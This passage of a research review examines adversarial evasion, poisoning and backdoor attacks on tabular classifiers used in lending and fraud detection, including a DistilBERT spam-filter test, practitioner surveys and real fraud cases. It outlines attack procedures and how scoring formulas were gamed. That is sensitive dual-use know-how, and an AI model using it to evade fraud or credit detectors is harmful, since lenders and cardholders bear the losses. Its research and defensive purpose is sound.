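A gradient is meaningful for a pixel but not for a category. Suppose a lender codes loan purposes as car = 1, furniture = 2 and holiday = 3. If the gradient points towards higher numbers, an attack that follows it moves a car loan towards furniture only because of the order of the list. Mathov and colleagues call such a derivative "arbitrary at best".

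They get around this by training a network that converts each row into a list of continuous numbers and places rows with the same label close together. A small classifier on top completes a surrogate model with usable gradients. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Choose the changeable feature with the largest gradient.
2. Calculate new values for all the features chosen so far.
3. Move each one to a valid value for its column.
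4. Stop if the prediction has changed enough.

The attack succeeded against the surrogate on 98.2% of the home loans, 94.4% of the patients and 99.8% of the listings. For the listings, success meant shifting the predicted price far enough. Successful attacks changed an average of 2.3, 3.5 and 5.3 features respectively. Only 14–38% of the altered rows also fooled tree-based models, but this rose to 30–61% when the attack chose features that mattered to the target instead of the surrogate.

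Mathov and colleagues conclude that models trained on mixed feature types are as susceptible to attack as those trained on images, but their experiments included no image models and so can't establish this. The experiments do show that mixed feature types alone did not protect the surrogate model, whose gradients the attacker could access.

Most of the changes were to categorical features, for example 4.3 of the 5.3 changes per listing. In *TabAttackBench*, by contrast, most attacks on neural networks rarely changed categories. The encoding and the distance measure probably explain much of the difference. Mathov and colleagues coded each category as a single integer and kept the number of changed features low, so switching a category counted the same as changing a number. Under one-hot encoding, a switch has an L2 distance of √2, which is more than moving a numerical feature across its full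 range from 0 to 1.

An attacker with an image file can alter every pixel, and a spammer writes the whole message, but loan applicants and patients can change much less of their data. Mathov and colleagues treated 22 features in a home-loan dataset and 81 in a patient dataset as impossible or very difficult to change. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) also points out that altered pixels immediately form a usable image, whereas an altered table row rarely corresponds directly to something in the real world.

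### What tables share with text

Attacks on text and on tables both involve discrete choices, such as replacing "free" with "complimentary" in a message or one card brand with another in a row. Both kinds of data also have rules, such as grammar and spelling for sentences, or permitted categories and totals that must add up for rows.

Text has looser rules than tabular data. A reader can still understand "netw0rk cust0mer", but a mistyped postcode is either a different postcode or an invalid one, and software may reject the form.

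People can also judge the meaning of an edited text. Researchers can ask ordinary readers whether a film review is still favourable after an attack has replaced some of its words. But even an experienced loan officer can only estimate from a row of 20 values how likely an applicant is to repay a loan.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested images and text side by side. Their image model correctly identified 98.63% of handwritten digits. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.15, its accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. With a budget of 0.30, PGD reduced it to 0.41%.

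The text model, a spam filter built on the language model DistilBERT, was 98.75% accurate on unaltered messages. The researchers altered a small set of spam messages by replacing some letters, adding spaces and appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The filter still caught every message it had caught before, and after the letter changes it also caught one it had originally missed.

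The image attacks used the model to choose their changes, while the text edits were fixed in advance, so these results do not show that text models are more robust. An optimised attack did far more damage to the tweet classifier described earlier.

Hummel and colleagues also did not test tabular data. A fair comparison of tables, images and text would need attacks of similar strength and comparable limits on how much each input may change. Such limits are hard to set because a distance of 0.15 between images has no obvious equivalent for a message or a loan application.

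### Does an attack on a table have to be imperceptible?

Ballet and colleagues argue that imperceptibility matters for tables as well as images, because a false loan application has to remain credible to an expert. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore concentrates its changes on features that the expert is likely to ignore, such as the number of pets. They used each feature's correlation with the label as a proxy for the expert's attention. In their tests, LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's, but smaller than DeepFool's when weighted by feature importance. No loan officer examined the altered rows, so the experiment did not test whether the changes were harder to notice.

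Kireev and colleagues consider imperceptibility poorly defined for tables and often irrelevant. They ask whether changing 200 dollars to 201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A fraudster who raises a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars and still evades the detector has succeeded, however obvious the change. They would limit the cost of the attacker's changes instead of their distance from the original input.

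An outlier test suits most automated decisions better than a measure of the altered row's distance from the original. Often nobody reads the row, and a reviewer who does usually has no original to compare it with, because the fraudster submits only the altered version. A reviewer who sees a payment of 2,000 dollars cannot tell that an earlier draft was for 200. The altered row has to look ordinary by itself, which an outlier test checks more directly.

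Imperceptibility still matters where people review decisions, and Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being detected. How much imperceptibility matters then depends on how carefully the defender checks.

### Does the true label have to stay the same?

Kireev and colleagues count a feasible, profitable change as an attack even if it alters the true label, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues test separately whether the row keeps its meaning. This difference matters little in fraud detection, because a payment made with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever its amount, time or device. It matters more in credit scoring, where some features affect the outcome that the model predicts.

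A person can usually check the true label of an altered image by looking at it, but an altered table row may not contain enough information to do this. For example, an unemployed loan applicant might change "unemployed" to "employed" on the form. If the applicant is lying, the risk of default is unchanged. If the applicant has found a job, the risk may have fallen, and approval may be correct. Both cases produce the same row, so no distance or outlier test can separate them.

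Mathov and colleagues offer a partial substitute by requiring that a valid attack leave the altered row reasonably likely among rows with its original label. However, their algorithm checks only that each value is possible for its own column, not that the row as a whole is likely.

Wrongly assuming that an altered row keeps its true label can be especially harmful in adversarial training, which trains the model on altered rows with their original labels. If those rows represent applicants who have really found work or repaid debts, the model learns to ignore genuine improvements. For credit scoring, it therefore makes sense to count a change as an attack only if the applicant can make it without reducing the real risk, for example by lying. Fraud detection rarely needs this condition.

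### A patch, a phrase and a combination of values

Poisoning that only flips labels works the same way on all three kinds of data, because it does not change the inputs. False labels are harder to detect in tables. A person can see that a picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, and most readers can recognise spam labelled as legitimate. A repaid loan recorded as a default can look like any other default, so the lender has to check it against independent payment records.

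Backdoor attacks differ more across the three data types. The trigger can be a visible patch in an image, such as a white square in one corner, or a rare phrase in a text. In a table, it can be a combination of ordinary values, such as a particular transaction amount, merchant type and hour.

An attacker can usually add a trigger to an image or text without overwriting much of it. A 3-by-3-pixel square covers about 1% of a 28-by-28 image, and a phrase can be added to text without removing any words. A table row has a fixed number of columns, so a three-feature trigger in a ten-column table overwrites 30% of the features. Overwriting them can remove evidence the model would otherwise use, break a relation between columns or even change the true label.

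The fixed columns of a table also help the attacker. A trigger always occupies the same columns, so a decision tree can isolate it with a few splits, whereas a text model has to recognise a trigger phrase that may appear anywhere in a message.

A person reviewing poisoned images may notice the same square in many of them, and a text search can find a repeated phrase. The closest equivalent of a visible patch in a table is an out-of-range value. A trigger that combines ordinary values has no such obvious sign, although genuine rows with the same combination can weaken it.

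### Which methods carry over to tables

| Method from image or text research | Use on tables | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | Carries over unchanged | It does not alter the features. |
| Training a surrogate and submitting the rows that fool it | Carries over unchanged as a procedure | It needs similar data, but the attack on the surrogate must still obey the table's constraints. |
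| FGSM, PGD and DeepFool | Need adapting | They need a suitable scale for each column, valid categories and consistent relations. |
| ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump | Need adapting | They need to keep values valid during the search, and ZOO needs larger steps against trees. |
| Word replacement | Needs adapting | Categories can be swapped like words, but they seldom have synonyms. |
| Adversarial training | Needs adapting | The altered rows must be feasible and their labels must still be correct. |
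| Backdoor patches and phrases | Need adapting | The trigger has to use existing columns that the attacker can set again later. |
| One distance limit on unscaled inputs | Loses its point | The choice of units decides which changes are allowed. |
| Comparing the original and altered inputs by eye | Loses its point | A reviewer normally sees only the altered row, and its true label is not visible. |
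| Rotating or shifting the input | Loses its point | The order of the columns has no spatial meaning. |

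## Reviews, practitioner surveys and observed attacks

Researchers have published dozens of attacks on tabular classifiers, but there is far less evidence of how often people use them against working systems. The available evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, a handful of reported frauds, and studies of people who change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule.

### The 2025 review of 53 studies

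Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in February and March 2025 for papers that combined "tabular data" with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example". The search found 853 distinct papers. Screening by title and abstract left 40, four of which were behind paywalls. They read the other 36 and kept the 22 that introduced a new attack on tabular models. Following citations and searching Google Scholar added another 31.

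More than half of the review's sample came from outside its main search, perhaps because many papers on fraud or intrusion detection never use the phrase "tabular data". The review excludes attacks that alter a real object, such as a program file, before it is converted into a row of data. It also excludes poisoning, because it defines adversarial attacks as evasion.

The 53 papers describe 61 attacks, of which 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and six fall in between. In *The Forgotten Domain*, a summary of the review, Dyrmishi calls the large share of black-box attacks a good sign, because they reflect more realistic threats. How realistic a black-box attack is depends on how it works. The review's tables list 24 that query the target model and only seven that rely on transfer. The HopSkipJump experiments showed that a black-box attack can need more than 100,000 queries per row.

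The table shows how many of the 53 studies built each practical consideration into their attack or tested it.

| Consideration | Studies |
|---|---|
| Success of the attack | 53 |
| Feasibility of the altered rows | 44 |
| Suitability of the datasets | 30 |
| Performance against defences | 19 |
| Time, memory or number of queries | 18 |
| Transfer to other models | 15 |
| Plausibility to a human observer | 11 |
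| Preservation of the row's meaning | 6 |

The feasibility figure includes any study that enforces at least one kind of constraint, which is a lenient standard. Structural constraints appear in 38 studies, mutability constraints in 33 and relation constraints in 28, but only 13 enforce all three. Some researchers argue that attacks on tabular data need not meet the criteria for plausibility or meaning, so the low figures for these do not always indicate neglect.

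These counts describe research habits and can't show how much danger a lender or card issuer faces, because a technique that appears in many papers may never have cost anyone money. Dyrmishi and colleagues also suspect that a new attack has to succeed to get published, so the published success rates probably leave out failed attacks. Among the studies they reviewed, they single out the Luxembourg overdraft experiment as an exception because it measured success by the bank's losses.

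Other practices make the results hard to compare or check. The studies used 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one study. Some, such as the iris flower measurements published in 1936, describe cases in which nobody would gain from a wrong label. Only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code, which makes the rest harder for other researchers to verify, though it may also make them harder for criminals to reuse.

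### What practitioners say they have met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. The respondents were unpaid and came from online communities and the researchers' own contacts. In an anonymous questionnaire, 24 of them (17.3%) said they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, but most of their descriptions did not concern an attack on a model.

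| What the respondent described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described evasion or poisoning, and some of these cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned users who sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. In one poisoning report, the respondent said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs.

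The other poisoning report, which was much more specific, described employees of a partner company who label training data, feel threatened by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Like the attacker in label-flipping experiments, these employees could corrupt training labels, but they wanted to protect their jobs rather than obtain a particular prediction. An organisation that looks for poisoning only among people who could profit from a wrong label would overlook them.

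The count excludes another relevant case because the respondent mentioned it later, when asked about privacy attacks. Users of an online service were testing comments to find out what triggered its spam and abuse filters, then sharing the results. This is a decision-based attack carried out by hand. Dividing the queries among many people also makes each account look less suspicious. A different respondent described something like poisoning, in which one very common malware family had made a new model worse. That respondent blamed a badly configured filter.

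The 3.6% figure is rough. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 8%, and this sample was not random. Several people declined to take part because they lacked knowledge or exposure, or thought the subject irrelevant to their work, which could make attacks look more common than they are. One declined for confidentiality reasons, which could make attacks look less common. The survey also covered every type of data, and only 5% of respondents worked in finance or insurance, so it gives no rate for tabular classifiers.

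About half of the respondents thought an attack on their systems was unlikely in the next 12 months, while 17.2% rated the likelihood high or very high. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. That is a good reason to discount outside attackers, but not employees, suppliers or customers whose transactions enter the next training set. Some respondents also misunderstood the attacks. For example, five people who dismissed evasion talked about their training data, which evasion does not alter.

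Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. Grosse and colleagues note that poisoning was these organisations' greatest concern. They also cite 15 interviews by Bieringer and colleagues that found evidence of rudimentary attacks, and a study of 83 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues that found low awareness of security. Organisations that can't detect attacks can't reliably report how many they have suffered, so their answers are better evidence of concern than of frequency.

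### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues on the gap between research and practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that this group, drawn from industry and universities, could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

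*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. An intruder has no access to the detector's gradients, outsiders normally cannot query the detector, and the features are tightly linked. The paper considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, so its agreement with the 2023 paper is not independent confirmation.

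The claim is plausible, but a defender would struggle to disprove it. An attacker can compute gradients privately on a surrogate model and submit only the finished row. The defender can't tell from that row whether the attacker followed a gradient, guessed or copied a friend's successful application. One would therefore expect no known cases whether nobody used gradients or a few careful people did.

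The argument also applies to only part of the research. Dyrmishi and colleagues classify 19 of their 61 attacks as gradient-based, and all 19 are white-box. Many of the others use searches, rules or trial and error. Even simple attacks can work well, as random changes did against Feedzai's fraud detector. If real attackers don't compute gradients, that may be partly because simpler methods are enough.

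*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a 2015 Bloomberg report on a scam artist who defrauded an African digital lender. He studied the lender's approvals for several months, used 30 SIM cards to generate data, and worked out how the lender's algorithms made decisions. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

In laboratory terms, he queried a black-box model, built a rough surrogate from its responses and used it to obtain loans. This took 30 SIM cards and patience, but he only had to learn what an approved customer looked like and did not have to keep his applications close to an original row.

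### Gaming a phone-based score in Nairobi

Digital lenders in Kenya and elsewhere calculate credit scores from the way applicants use their phones. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a digital lender. To test whether people would change their behaviour to suit such a score, Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions.

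The experiment had three parts:

1. In control weeks, participants used their phones normally, and the researchers learned which behaviours predicted income, intelligence and other characteristics.
2. In other weeks, the app paid participants to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the participant had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what each change would earn.

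The income formula added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs the participant ½·c·d², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If the formula pays β per unit, the participant gains β·d, and the most profitable change is

d = β / c.

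They estimated c at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. A typical participant who knew the formula should therefore send about 0.395/0.035 = 11 fewer texts a week but make only 0.625/0.48 = 1.3 more calls. The number of texts is a much weaker basis for a score than its correlation with income suggests, because people can easily change how many they send.

The researchers used these estimates to train a second, "strategy-robust" formula that predicts well after people have responded to it. For income, it cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, dropped incoming texts, added a small deduction for evening texts and reduced the payment for calls only slightly.

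Across all characteristics, the typical gap between the payment a person received and the payment due for their true characteristic was $3.78 when the standard formulas were secret and $4.64 when participants could see them, an increase of 23%. When participants could see the robust formulas, the gap was $4.13, or 9.3% more than with the secret standard formulas.

Secrecy mattered a great deal. The estimated effects were in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time when participants did not know the formula, compared with 75.4% when they did. Without the formula, participants apparently had little idea how high earners used their phones. But each challenge lasted only about a week, and Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain in an online appendix that nobody received a secret formula after seeing a published one for the same characteristic. The scam artist had months to learn, so the experiment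 probably overstates how long secrecy would protect a lender.

The evidence for any single formula is much weaker. Participants who saw the income formula made more calls and sent fewer texts on average, but neither change was statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two disclosed income formulas was not significant either. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with, so these formulas could not lose much accuracy.

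It is also unclear how well the results carry over to lending. The small rewards would discourage effort, but participants were allowed to game the app and risked no penalty. Payments rose gradually with the score, whereas a lender's decision can depend on a single threshold. An applicant just below that threshold might try much harder than the participants did.

People also alter what they report to public programmes. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the same research, cites two examples. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that determined who qualified for benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social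 security budget.

Both cases involved false entries in a table that determined who received help, though neither involved an attack on a machine-learning model. The Indonesian result does not show that gaming is always severe. The title of the original paper, by Banerjee and colleagues, refers to the "(lack of) distortionary effects" of such tests.

### Separating incidents from demonstrations

Lists of real-world attacks often mix crimes with research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines allegedly real cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, a real attacker would not have achieved their goal even if the attack had worked. In others, academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a production system, so it is unclear who else would want to do it. Kumar and colleagues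 list Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as companies that had faced adversarial attacks, and those cases need the same scrutiny.

A confirmed incident should meet three conditions: somebody deliberately changed the data, they stood to gain from the result, and the change affected the model's decision. The table applies these conditions to cases involving loans, fraud, spam and training labels.

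| Case | Deliberate change | Gain for the attacker | Effect on the model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| African digital lender, 2015 | Yes, according to a press report | $30,000 | Probably; he had studied its approvals |
| Sabotaged training labels | Yes, according to an anonymous respondent | Possibly protection of their jobs | Reported harm to the models |
| Users probing spam filters | Yes, according to an anonymous respondent | Messages that get past the filter | Not established |
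| Fuliza loans in Kenya, 2022 | Organised fraud | Unrepaid loans | Not established |
| Sony's test on a production fraud detector | Yes, by researchers | None | Yes; six of 44 altered frauds passed |

The Fuliza case shows how easily a fraud can be mistaken for an attack on a model. Fuliza is an overdraft service attached to the Kenyan mobile-money system M-Pesa. *How Scammers Performed Fuliza Heist* (Techweez, 2023) reports that the fund's managers noticed a sharp rise in loan applications from borrowers who then failed to repay. Investigators found that agents authorised to register SIM cards had helped sign up more than 123,000 new phone numbers in January 2022.

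The report doesn't establish whether the fraudsters had learned which accounts the service would approve or had simply opened enough accounts for many small loans to add up. In the second case, a model robust to every evasion attack would not have stopped them, but better identity checks might have.

### Why successful attacks go uncounted

A successful evasion is recorded as an ordinary transaction. If 100 fraudsters alter their payments to fool a detector and 70 succeed, the issuer can count at most the 30 that the detector stopped. If 95 succeed, it can count at most five. A drop in detected attacks can therefore mean that attacks have become rarer or that a larger share of them succeed.

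The card issuer learns about some of the frauds its detector missed when cardholders complain, but a complaint does not reveal how the payment got through. Detectors also miss many frauds that nobody altered to evade them, and the issuer cannot tell these from altered ones because it has no original version to compare. Lenders have even less evidence. A borrower who manipulates a credit score and then defaults looks like any other defaulter, and one who repays never attracts attention. In a poisoning attack, months can pass between the insertion of a false row into the training data and the wrong prediction it causes.

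The reported incidents are therefore likely to be the large and careless ones. The scam artist took $30,000 in one day, and the Fuliza fraud caused a surge in applications that was obvious to its managers. Someone who took a few hundred dollars a month might never be reported. The same selection bias affects the claim about gradients, because that claim is based on attackers whom defenders have identified.

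A year without signs of an attack is stronger evidence that there was none if an attack would probably have been noticed. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is gaming its model. If it had a 10% chance of noticing such an attack within a year, a year without any sign lowers the probability of an attack to 0.45/0.95, or 47%. If it had an 80% chance of noticing, the probability falls to 0.10/0.60, or 17%.

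A card issuer could improve its chances of noticing evasion by investigating a random sample of the payments its detector accepts, including those with very low risk scores. It could then estimate how much fraud gets through, including fraud that victims don't report. Comparing the missed frauds with earlier blocked payments from the same device or account might also show that someone had been adjusting payments to get past the detector.
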